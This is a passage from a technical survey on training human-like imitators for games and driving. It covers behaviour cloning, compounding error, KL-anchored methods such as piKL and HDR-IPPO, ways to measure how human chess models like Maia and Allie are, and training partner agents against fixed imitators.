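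Even when each half of the data comes from different people, the two imitators share the same filters, inputs and source of players. Carroll and colleagues concede that their practice imitator is very likely closer to the test imitator than to a real person.

### One model of everyone, or one per person

In the corridor, people step right 80% of the time. This could mean that everyone steps right four times out of five, or that 80% of people always step right and the rest always step left. A single imitator fitted to everyone, with no memory, behaves the same in both cases. But if people have fixed habits, a robot could notice which way someone stepped at the first meeting and pass that person without fail from then on. The robot cannot learn to do this from the single imitator, because the imitator's last step doesn't help predict its next one.

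The original Maia project dealt with differences in skill by training nine separate models. Its successor, Maia-2, is one network with a learned list of numbers for each of eleven rating bands, so what it learns from one band can help with the others. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two on players neither had been adapted to. Maia-2 matched only slightly more of the players' moves, but its perplexity was lower, at 4.53 against Maia's 5.45.

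Players of equal strength still differ in style. An earlier attempt to adapt Maia to individuals worked only with about 5,000 games per person, which take roughly 1,000 hours to play. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have that many, and with 1,000 games the adapted model was worse than the original. Tang and colleagues got the requirement down to about 20 games with a method called Maia4All:

1. They chose very active players at every level, whom they call prototypes, and gave each one a separate list of numbers in place of the rating band's. They then retrained Maia-2 on these players' games. A network that had only ever needed to distinguish eleven groups now had to respond to differences between individuals.
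2. They trained a second network to recognise which prototype had played a given set of moves. For a new player, it finds the most similar prototypes, and a weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's starting point.
3. They adjusted that list to fit the new player's own games and left the rest of the network alone.

With 20 games per person, Maia4All matched 53.2% of moves, against 51.5% for Maia-2. Adapting Maia-2 directly, without the first two steps, reached only 51.9%. Adjusting the whole network in the third step did slightly worse with 20 games and slightly better with 500, perhaps because 20 games are too few to retrain so many numbers. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the fitted list need not correspond to a named trait, such as aggressiveness.

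The 20-game figure depends on having many games from other people. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) puts the requirement at about 2,500 games per prototype. No comparable supply of games exists for the Overcooked kitchens, so a pooled model is the only realistic choice there.

Modelling individuals can barely improve the prediction of each move and still have a visible effect over a whole game. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight of the world's best chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. One method takes the five most likely moves from a shared model and adjusts their probabilities to the player's style. It lowered the average loss by 0.009, which makes the move actually played about 1% more probable. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared their openings with those in 1,609 real games between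 the same players. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, personalising the models reduced the distance from 0.55 to 0.44. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight fitted styles to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match. Part of the reduction in distance may come from the small number of real games per pair, between 25 and 131, and the method did not make the pattern of wins, draws and losses any more realistic.

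A partner agent that will work with strangers needs practice with people who differ from each other and are each fairly consistent, rather than a model of any particular person. An imitator that takes the history of the game as input can provide some of this practice, because its own earlier actions show what kind of player it should be. Researchers can also have the imitator randomly choose a hidden style at the start of each game.

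### Alternatives to behaviour cloning

The best-known alternative to behaviour cloning is *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded human behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns through reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human. The imitator acts during training, so it gets feedback on situations its own actions create. Behaviour cloning provides no such feedback, and a cloned imitator can fail in situations unlike the recorded ones.

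Behaviour cloning is much simpler, however, because it needs only the recordings. It doesn't require a simulator or two networks that must be kept in balance as they train against each other. Carroll and colleagues tried both methods in preliminary experiments and found that behaviour cloning gave better models of people, though they report no figures. Tang and colleagues add that many imitation methods rely on the imitator returning to situations like the recorded ones, which nobody can guarantee in chess after the opening.

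GAIL also penalises an imitator less for leaving out what a minority of people do. Its basic form minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the human probabilities and the imitator's with the average of the two. For an imitator that always steps right in the corridor, this divergence is only 0.07 out of a possible 0.69, while the cross-entropy is infinite. Cross-entropy's harsher penalty is better for a practice partner. GAIL may be more useful to game designers who want control over style. *UBCL* (2025) describes MultiGAIL, a version with several discriminators that can blend different kinds of player while the game is running.

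Newer generative models have their clearest advantage when actions are continuous quantities. Suppose half of drivers avoid an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left and half by steering 20 degrees right. A model trained to predict one angle with the smallest squared error will predict the average, zero, and drive straight into the obstacle. Koster and colleagues' bins solve this problem for a single number, but ten bins for each of a robot arm's seven joints would make ten million combinations. A *diffusion model* starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until an action remains, so it can produce either swerve rather than their average. It needs several passes through the network for each action, which slows down practice. It would not have this advantage in Overcooked, Hanabi or chess, where an ordinary network already gives every possible action its own probability.

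Language models can imitate people who were never recorded doing the task. Hanna describes a project that used interviews and surveys to build agents representing 1,052 real people. The agents predicted people's answers to survey questions held back from them 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

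## Keeping the imitator competent and still human

Behaviour cloning trains an imitator on situations that people reached, but when the imitator plays, its own actions lead to the next situation. Eventually it makes a move that nobody in the recordings would have made, and the game reaches a situation that the recordings do not cover. The imitator is then more likely to make another strange move, which takes the game even further from the data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

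### How a clone drifts

Suppose that an imitator trained only by behaviour cloning (a *clone*) makes a strange move on 1% of turns while the situation is familiar. A three-player game of Hanabi lasts about 58 turns. If the clone recovered at once every time, it would make about 0.6 strange moves in an average game. If it never recovered from the first one, it would make about 14.

The three-player clones that Dizdarević and colleagues trained drifted far from human play. They matched 51% of moves in unseen human games, which is respectable because the game often offers several sensible moves. But when three copies played together, they lost all their lives and scored zero in 70.92% of games. None of the recorded three-player teams scored below 2. The two-player clones, trained on twice as much data, did better, but one still scored zero in 11% of games and the other in 18%.

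The usual test of an imitator does not reveal this problem, because every prediction starts from a position that people reached. The same gap between accuracy and competence appears in driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of recorded driving, and it chose the recorded action 97–99% of the time. When it controlled every car in a simulated scene, only half of the cars reached their destinations, while 14% hit another vehicle and 13% left the road. Compounding error was only part of the cause, since replaying the recorded actions also took more than 12% of cars off the road, probably because the researchers had to estimate those actions from noisy position data.

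More data slows the drift. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, compared clones in a newer simulator. A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving completed 28% of trips safely, and one trained on 30 hours completed 69%, which is still far below competent driving.

### A price for leaving the human policy

Behaviour cloning ignores the task's reward, but in an unfamiliar situation the reward is a good clue to what a person would do. Someone who has never been down to the last life in Hanabi will still hesitate to play an unknown card. The solution is to train the imitator to seek reward, with a penalty for departing from the clone, which serves as the *anchor policy*. Without the penalty, self-play would soon replace human habits with private conventions.

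Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version piKL. Write $\tau(a)$ for the anchor's probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ for the reward that the action can be expected to bring. piKL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets its price. The solution is

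$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero by setting $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose that people choose the first of two moves 70% of the time, but the second is worth 1 point more.

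| $\lambda$ | First move (anchor 0.7, value 0) | Second move (anchor 0.3, value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% |

At $\lambda = 10$ the policy is still almost identical to the human one, while at $\lambda = 0.1$ it maximises reward. These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. A given $\lambda$ restrains the policy much less in Hanabi, where up to 25 points are at stake, than in a game worth 1 point.

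If the anchor gave every action the same probability, the formula would be Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. In that model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much value it loses compared with the other actions. The human anchor partly corrects this weakness by giving mistakes that people often make a high starting probability.

The formula lowers the probability of a mistake more when the mistake would lose more points. If a Hanabi clone gives a 5% probability to a play that would lose the team 15 points on average, piKL with $\lambda = 10$ lowers it to about 1%. The probability of a mistake that loses half a point, also starting at 5%, falls only to 4.8%. This is useful for a drifting clone, because a team that loses its third life loses its whole score. Jacob and colleagues found in the games they examined that piKL was particularly good at preventing such losses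 while keeping the human signalling habits.

### piKL in chess, Go and Diplomacy

The first version of piKL did no further training and instead estimated each move's value by searching ahead during play. In chess and Go, it could use the standard search method almost unchanged, because that method already approximately solves a similar problem, favoring high-value moves while staying close to the network's initial move probabilities.

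McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia match fewer human moves. Jacob and colleagues tried gentler settings, with only 50 trial continuations per move, and got the opposite result. The share of moves matched rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100. For the lower-rated group, it dropped to 47.4% when the anchor had too little weight. In Go, a model of professional players improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains in accuracy are small, but in some settings the searching version also won more than 90% of its games against the clone.

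Strong players plan ahead, and a network that chooses moves without searching ahead apparently cannot reproduce all of that planning. The 1900 version of Maia played hundreds of rating points below the people it copied, so some of the strength that search added was strength the real players had.

Diplomacy is harder because seven players write their orders at the same time, so the value of a move depends on the others' orders. piKL simulates the current turn for many rounds. In each round, every player draws a move from roughly the formula above, using the average value of each move so far. The final policy is the average over all rounds. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the clone did, and a single piKL agent playing against six clones took 21% of the points, compared with an equal share of 14%. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it took 53%, more than the 46–47% that search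 achieved with no penalty. Staying a little closer to human play seems to have helped because the other six players were imitating people.

Bakhtin and colleagues saw using the same $\lambda$ for everyone as a limitation, so their extension, DiL-piKL, draws each player's $\lambda$ from a range of values, as if some people were careful and others went by habit. This can make large mistakes much more likely than they would be under a single $\lambda$. Suppose in the example above that half of the players have $\lambda = 10$ and half have $\lambda = 0.1$. Together they choose the worse move 34% of the time, the same as with a single $\lambda$ of 0.66. Now suppose that move is worse by 10 points instead of 1. The mixed group still chooses it 23% of the time, but under the single $\lambda$ its probability is less than one in a million. Real people do make some very large mistakes, so the mixture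 is more believable.

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL to train Diplodocus, an agent that plays with a low $\lambda$ and models the other players with a range of values that includes high ones. The same calculation therefore produces both the imitators and the partner agent. In a 200-game tournament, with one agent and six people in each game, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, and an agent trained as a best response to plain clones averaged 23%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap is too small to rank the agents. The difference was clearer during training, when agents without the penalty became worse at predicting people over time, even one that had started as a clone.

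### Repairing the Hanabi imitators

Dizdarević and colleagues built the penalty into a second stage of training. The imitator begins as an exact copy of the clone and plays 5 billion steps of Hanabi with copies of itself, while training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reinforces actions that led to more reward than expected. The weight $\lambda$ now lies between 0 and 1, and the final imitators used values from 0.1 to 0.3. The method is called human-data-regularised independent PPO (HDR-IPPO).

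HDR-IPPO uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, the same direction as behaviour cloning. piKL's direction, which Ke and colleagues proposed, lets a policy drop one of the human options for a moderate penalty. In the two-move example, dropping the first move altogether gives a divergence of 1.2 in piKL's direction and an infinite divergence in HDR-IPPO's. If piKL's objective used HDR-IPPO's direction, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the first move would keep a probability of 7% instead of 0.01%. That should suit a practice partner, although Jacob and colleagues found that the direction was not critical for their purposes.

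The second stage nearly eliminated scores of zero. Three-player teams of repaired imitators scored zero in 0.27% of games, and their average score rose by about 15 points, to 21. However, the imitators predicted people's moves slightly less accurately, matching 3 to 8 percentage points fewer than the clones they came from.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared two statistics of whole games. The first measures how much players know about a card when they play it, from 0 for nothing to 1 for both colour and number. Three-player human teams averaged 0.42 and both imitators 0.44. The second is how often players give a hint when they have a hint token available. People did so 49% of the time and the imitators 46–47%. The two-player figures were at least as close. Both statistics are averages, so two players with quite different conventions could produce the same values.

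Games that mix the repaired imitators with the clones are better evidence that the repair preserved the conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two repaired imitators, so it must have responded correctly to many of their hints.

The researchers then removed the penalty and trained again from the same clone. The resulting model averaged only 4.0 points with copies of itself and 6.9 with two repaired imitators. In a separate two-player experiment, training without the penalty produced a competent team that never scored zero in 5,000 games, but it had learned a different way to play Hanabi. It matched only 33% of human moves, compared with 67% for the clone it started from, and it played poorly with that clone.

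The repaired imitators are now the standard partners in a public test of other agents, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tried them with people. The researchers went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the website's conventions. Most of the failures came from confusing one convention with another, as a person might.

### Drivers that people could share a road with

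Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained drivers by self-play, using their 30-minute clone as the anchor and the divergence in the same direction as in HDR-IPPO. The only reward was 1 point for reaching the destination. In the 200 training scenes, 93% of cars reached it and 3% collided. In 10,000 new scenes, 87% reached it and 6.4% collided.

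Self-play without the penalty did about as well when the driver was among copies of itself, but worse when a single car drove among replays of real traffic. In the training scenes, the unpenalised driver collided with replayed traffic 24% of the time and the anchored one 10%. The anchored drivers also stayed about 60% closer to the routes and timing of the people they replaced. The replayed cars could not brake or swerve, so some of these collisions would not have happened if people had been driving them.

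The anchored drivers had copied some but not all of the clone's faults. They left the road much less often than the clone did, but they left it more often when the penalty was stronger.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large imitation model that sees the whole scene. On the self-driving company Waymo's realism score, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones, self-play alone reached 0.710, the anchored drivers 0.741 and the imitation model 0.766. The anchored drivers were slightly less realistic than the model they learned from, but they ran about ten times as fast, which is a considerable advantage when they have to supply billions of steps of practice.

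Cornelisse and colleagues again used 30 minutes of human driving, combined with 20 billion steps of self-play. In replayed traffic, drivers anchored to this data caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% without the anchor. The anchor also raised their realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and a longer recording did not raise it further. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving was again the most realistic, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored drivers' collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

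Among other things, the anchor makes the cars less hasty. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so the best policy is to arrive as soon as possible. Unanchored cars finished their trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for anchored ones. People want to arrive in reasonable time, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as *satisficing* rather than optimising. An imitator trained on reward can therefore become less human even when it makes no mistakes, because the reward leaves out things that people care about.

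### When the imitator outplays the people it copies

An earlier Hanabi experiment shows most clearly how much reward is too much. Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, in which teams averaged 15.9 points. They then applied piKL at different strengths.

| Policy | Average score with a copy of itself | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
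| Clone | 8.8 | 63.6% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 15.2 | about the same |
| $\lambda = 2$ | 21.6 | 62.4% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 23.1 | 56.0% |
| $\lambda = 0$ (no penalty) | 20.2 | 25.3% |

The version with $\lambda = 10$ looks like the best model of these players. It recovered nearly all the points the clone had been losing, without losing accuracy. The version with $\lambda = 2$ scored almost 6 points more than people did, but its move-matching accuracy was only about 1 percentage point lower, so that measure alone would barely show that it had stopped playing like the people in the recordings. It would mislead a partner agent that practiced with it, because it would rescue games that real teammates would lose.

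By this standard, the imitators that Dizdarević and colleagues built have not gone too far. The two-player imitators averaged 22.8 points, compared with 23.1 for people, and the three-player imitators scored about 2 points lower than people did in three-player games.

An imitator should at least match people's average score, but it can do so while making mistakes that people don't make. The penalty applies equally to a clone's own blunders and to those it copied correctly from people, so the reward suppresses both. In the earlier game, a teammate's mistake turns 8 points into 1. If people make that mistake 45% of the time, the safe plan is slightly better. But if a clone has learned that rate exactly, piKL with $\lambda = 10$ lowers it to 29%, and a partner agent that trains with the modified clone will choose the risky plan, which is the worse choice with real people.

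Ideally, the anchor would be strong where there are plenty of recordings and weak where there are none. A single $\lambda$ cannot do that. In situations far from the data, the repaired imitator's behaviour comes largely from practice with copies of itself, and there are no recordings to check whether people would act the same way. Diplodocus adjusts $\lambda$ for the first turn, which every recorded game of Diplomacy includes. It plays that turn with a $\lambda$ 100 times as high as on later turns, so that it opens more like a person.

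## Measuring how human an imitator is

The Hanabi imitator with $\lambda = 2$ matched people's moves almost as well as the clone did, but it played much better than they did. An imitator can therefore look human on one measure and not on another. Chess is the best place to compare the measures, because several teams have trained imitators on public Lichess games and tested them in different ways.

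### Matching single moves

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built the imitator Allie and tested it on 884,049 positions from blitz games. Later projects have used the same positions. The table shows the results Monroe and colleagues report for this test set, along with each network's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Model | Human moves matched | Parameters |
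|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Original Maia models | 51.6% | 92 million in total |

GPT-3.5 is a general language model that OpenAI never intended to play chess. It still beat Maia-2, perhaps because it received all the moves so far, while Maia-2 receives only the current position.

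*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) uses a separate small network for each of 14 rating bands. On the 96% of the test set that Johnson could reconstruct, it matched 56.2% of moves, compared with 57.3% for Maia-3 and 52.2% for Maia-2.

Results from different test sets are not comparable. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.2% on rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and attributes 5.2 points of that to the record of recent moves and 2.4 to the clock. Without either, the model would score about 47.6%, well below Maia-2, which also uses only the position. Part of the gain probably made up for a weak starting point, since Monroe and colleagues gained only 1.4 points by adding earlier positions.

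The choice of positions also affects the score. The shared test set leaves out opening moves and moves people made when short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026. Maia-3 matched 57.5% of moves with the usual filters, 57.0% on all blitz positions with no filters, and 55.5% when they also added faster and slower games. Their own model, which is the same size but also takes the clock as input, scored 57.9%, 57.6% and 56.8% respectively.

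### Why no model can match every move

Even one player will not always repeat a choice in the same position, as Tang, Jiao and colleagues point out in *Maia-2* (2024), so accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. Over many situations $s$, the ceiling is

$$\text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_a p(a \mid s),$$

where $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that people take action $a$.

Johnson's data allow a direct estimate of this ceiling in positions that occurred more than 1,000 times in the training games, mostly in openings and endgames. For these positions, Johnson counted the moves people had played. The most popular recorded move matched 52.4% of people's choices in later games, and ChessMimic matched 53.0%. ChessMimic is probably close to the limit here for any model given only the recent moves and the player's rating band. But these positions made up only 3.2% of the test set, and the ceiling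 may be different in others.

The ceiling also depends on what information the model has. If everyone in the corridor has a fixed habit, a model with a record of each person's past steps could match every step after the first meeting, while one that cannot tell people apart could match only 80%.

Accuracy levels off near 50% for weak players. In Johnson's sample of 4.8 million positions from April 2026, Maia-3 matched 51.4% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 61.9% of those by players rated 2200 or higher. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better model has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for a move are harder to learn.

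The effect of network size supports this explanation. Increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters added only 0.9 points for the weakest group in Johnson's sample, but 2.7 points for the strongest. A score of 51% on beginners may therefore be as close to the ceiling as 62% on experts, so the lower score doesn't show that the model imitates beginners badly.

### The probability of the human's move

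Cross-entropy, $L$, is easier to interpret as $e^{-L}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the humans' moves. This is 1 divided by the perplexity. Tang and colleagues found that this mean was about 15% higher for Maia-2 than for the best of the original Maia models, although on another test set Maia-2 matched the human's move less than 2 percentage points more often.

*Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compares three models on 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026. They are Marcus's own Chessbook-1, which plays training games on the website Chessbook; Maia-3; and Allie 2.0, which has 5.6 billion parameters. The three were practically tied on both measures used. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the human moves, and the other two matched 57.3% each. The typical probability that a model assigned to the human's move was 27.9% for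 Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1.

### Small errors over a whole game

Suppose an imitator plays like a person except that it makes a strange blunder on 5% of its moves. In a 40-move game, it would make two blunders on average, and it would make none in only 13% of games ($0.95^{40}$), so its opponents would soon notice.

Tests on single moves would barely detect the problem. The blunders are never the model's first choice, so its accuracy does not change. The typical probability of the human's move falls by a twentieth, for example from 27.6% to 26.2%. If the strange blunders happened on only 1% of moves, a third of 40-move games would still contain at least one, but the typical probability would fall only to 27.3%, a drop as small as the gap between Maia-3 and Chessbook-1.

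A direct way to look for such errors is to have the imitator play people and compare its strength with theirs. Zhang and colleagues did this on Lichess, in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 players. They told each version of Allie except one to imitate someone of the opponent's rating. They grouped the opponents by rating, used the results to estimate Allie's rating against each group, and measured the gap between that estimate and the group's rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent usually scores about 75%.

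Without search, Allie's playing strength differed from its opponents' ratings by 127 points on average. It was close to the right strength against players rated around 1100, but against players rated around 2500 it performed like a 2136-rated player. The researchers then added a search that examined more continuations in positions where a person would think for longer. The average gap fell to 49 points, and against the 2500-rated group Allie performed at 2528. Its accuracy, the usual test, rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, even though its playing strength against experts had risen by almost 400 points. With search, however, Allie played about 100 points too strongly against the 1100-rated group.

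Matching a person's strength is not enough to make an imitator humanlike. Marcus found that Stockfish, limited to a player's rating, chose the same move as the player only 24–40% of the time.

An imitator with an adjustable rating should also change sensibly as the rating goes up. Tang and colleagues found that the predicted probability of the correct move rose at every step from beginner to expert in 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in about 1% for the original models, which had learned each level separately. Real players may not improve so smoothly in every position, but an agent that practises with partners of several levels could learn the wrong lessons if a simulated beginner sees a threat that the next level up misses.

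### Strength, time and haste

Marcus also graded the three models out of 100 on several abilities:

| Ability | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Playing at the right strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing when short of time | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | none | 73 |

According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, while Allie 2.0 plays at the wrong strength at both ends of the rating scale. Marcus built one of the competitors and chose the grading scale, so the exact grades should be treated with some caution. But the table does not always favor Marcus's own model, since Allie 2.0 gets the best grades for predicting moves and for playing in a hurry. Maia-3 was unlikely to do well in the last two rows, because its developers removed hurried moves from its training data and never trained it to predict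 thinking time.

Dziwniel and Lu examined time pressure more carefully. They trained two nearly identical networks and gave only one of them the clock. The network with the clock matched 56.2% of moves overall, and the other matched 55.5%. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the figures were 59.1% and 56.6%.

Both networks matched players' moves more often in severe time trouble than when players had plenty of time, although people play worse in a hurry. Time trouble usually comes late in the game, when there may be fewer sensible moves. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as games went on. High accuracy in time trouble therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how haste changes the way people play.

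To test that, Dziwniel and Lu used Stockfish to measure how much each move gave away. People lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had plenty of time and 1.36 when they had almost none. In severe time trouble, the average loss of the network with the clock was within 0.02 pawns of the human average, while that of the network without it was 0.15 pawns too low.

They also counted blunders in positions where the players had been short of time. In the most hurried positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network given the clock on 11.4%, and the network without it on 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first network the same positions but with plenty of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0%. So the difference came from the clock, and not just from the kind of position that comes up late in a game.

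If the chance of a blunder were the same on every move, a person would blunder at least once in ten hurried moves 71% of the time, and the network without the clock would do so 63% of the time. A partner agent that practised with that network would rely too readily on a hurried partner. Even if the overall rates matched perfectly, the network might blunder in different positions than people do, so the rate is most useful alongside a test of single moves.

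An imitator can also copy how long people take to move. In severe time trouble, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The network given the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1 seconds. The correlation between predicted and actual thinking time was 0.70 for Allie and 0.41 for ChessMimic, where 1 would be perfect.

### The likeliest move or a random draw

All these whole-game results depend on how the program picks a move from the model's probabilities. The original Maia models always play the most likely move, which makes them stronger than the players they learned from.

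Suppose that in a certain kind of position, 70% of players at some level find a good move and the other 30% make one of several mistakes. Over 40 such positions, a person makes 12 mistakes on average, while a program that always plays the most likely move makes none. In a position where 55% of players fall into a trap, the program falls into it every time. The program therefore never makes the less common mistakes and makes the most common ones too often.

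Zhang and colleagues tried both methods with Allie, but most of their results don't allow a fair comparison. They told the version that played the most likely move to always imitate a 2500-rated player, and the version that drew moves at random to imitate a player at its opponent's level. Against opponents rated around 2500, these instructions were nearly the same. The first version performed at a rating of 2260 against those opponents and the second at 2136, so always choosing the most likely move seems to have added about 120 points.

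Drawing at random, or *sampling*, means playing each move as often as the model predicts people would. In the first example, a program that samples from accurate predictions makes 12 mistakes in 40 positions on average, just as people do. Dziwniel and Lu used sampling in their tests of move quality, so the network with the clock could reproduce the human rate of blunders. It would presumably have blundered much less if it had always played the move it predicted was most likely.

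The disadvantage of sampling is that if the model wrongly gives absurd moves any probability, it will eventually play one. This may be why Allie without search did so badly against experts, who seldom blunder and quickly punish their opponents' blunders.

CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the software for running that model, has two settings that limit this, temperature and *top-p*. Top-p keeps only the most likely moves that together reach a chosen share of the probability. If the model gives five moves probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11%, 3% and 1%, and top-p is 95%, the program keeps the first three, which add up to 96%, and scales their probabilities up to about 62.5%, 26% and 11.5%.

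A top-p limit prevents strange blunders, but it can also prevent real mistakes that only 3% of people make. An imitator for training a partner agent should start with temperature 1 and no top-p limit. If it then makes blunders in whole games that people do not make, improving the model is better than tightening the limit, because the limit removes both kinds of rare move.

### Asking people

Tang and colleagues ran a trial on Lichess that randomly matched each person who challenged their bot with either the original Maia or Maia-2. Players asked Maia-2 for a rematch 41.2% of the time and the original 40.3% of the time. Each version would need to have played about 24,000 games for a difference this small to stand out clearly from chance. The rematch rate measures whether people want to play again, which may depend as much on how hard the bot is to beat as on how human it seems. Tang and colleagues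 present the trial as a test of engagement.

Players' comments can reveal faults that averages don't show. After games against Allie, many players were positive, but several complained that it blundered late in the game and thought for too long when only one move made sense. The late blunders can be consistent with the finding that Allie's accuracy improves as the game goes on, because a few terrible moves at the end can ruin a game without noticeably lowering the share of its moves that match human moves. The players knew they were facing a program, so they may have looked for faults they would have forgiven in a person.

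Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a proper Turing test, in which players do not know whether their opponent is a person or a program. The Navigation Turing Test applies the idea to movement in video games. Judges watch videos of characters navigating a game world and decide which ones a person is controlling. If the imitation is perfect, judges will be right half the time. It is harder to infer from the judges' results that an imitation is perfect, because even if they get 50 of 100 judgements right, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

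Judges who only watch an imitator can also miss behavior that matters to a teammate. For example, a character may walk through a kitchen like a person but never step aside for the other cook. For cooperative tasks, judges would learn more by playing with the imitator than by watching it.

### Choosing a measure

1. To choose between versions of a model, compare their cross-entropy on actions by people who were not in the training data. Report accuracy as well, separately for each level of skill. For a coaching tool that only has to predict a learner's next move, these tests may be enough.
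2. For a practice partner, run whole games with sampled actions. Compare the scores and the rate of serious mistakes with those of people, in each condition that the partner agent will meet, such as a shortage of time.
3. If the task runs in real time, compare how long the imitator and people take to act.
4. For an opponent that is supposed to pass for a person, add a blind test with players of the right level. A practice partner can do without this test, provided that it responds to its teammate as people do.

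## Training a partner agent against the imitator

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used their Overcooked imitators as training partners. They stopped training the imitator, made it part of the game, and trained a second network to score as many points as possible. Later projects still follow this procedure.

### Making the imitator part of the kitchen

What happens next in a two-player game depends on both players. Write $T(s' \mid s, a, h)$ for the probability that the game moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the person takes action $h$. If an imitator with the fixed policy $\pi_H$ takes the person's place, the agent is playing a game with the rule

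$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_h \pi_H(h \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, h).$$

The sum covers the imitator's six possible actions and weights each outcome by the probability that the imitator takes that action. The left side no longer contains $h$, so this is an ordinary single-agent problem that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on.

Suppose that when the agent tries to step onto a tile, the imitator tries to step onto it too 30% of the time. When both try, the cooks collide and neither moves. For the agent, this is the same as a patch of floor where 30% of steps fail. The agent will learn to walk around that patch if the detour is short enough, without representing the other cook as a person with plans.

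The imitator has to stay fixed, because $P$ would keep changing if the imitator were learning too. The formula also assumes that the imitator responds only to the present situation. Carroll and colleagues' imitators do so with one exception. They sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made any imitator that had been stuck in one place for three steps take a random action.

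If the imitator differs from people, the transition rule $P$ is wrong too, and the agent may learn a policy that works very well with the imitator but not with people. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues likened the wrong kind of training partner to a wrong transition rule.

The agent's goal is the highest joint return,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

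where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$. Carroll and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a soup served 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as one served immediately. To maximise $J$, they used PPO, which reinforces actions that turned out better than expected but limits how far the policy can move after each batch of games. Each batch held 12,000 steps, enough for 30 full games.

### Why training starts with self-play

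In most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent imitator from the start never learned to play well and left the imitator to earn the points alone.

Suppose the imitator earns 100 points alone, 60 with a clumsy beginner in the way, and 160 with a skilled partner. The beginner can gain 40 points just by standing in a corner. To gain another 60, it has to learn to fetch onions, fill a pot, wait and serve. Most of its attempts while learning will get in the imitator's way and lower the score, so training can easily stall at 100 points.

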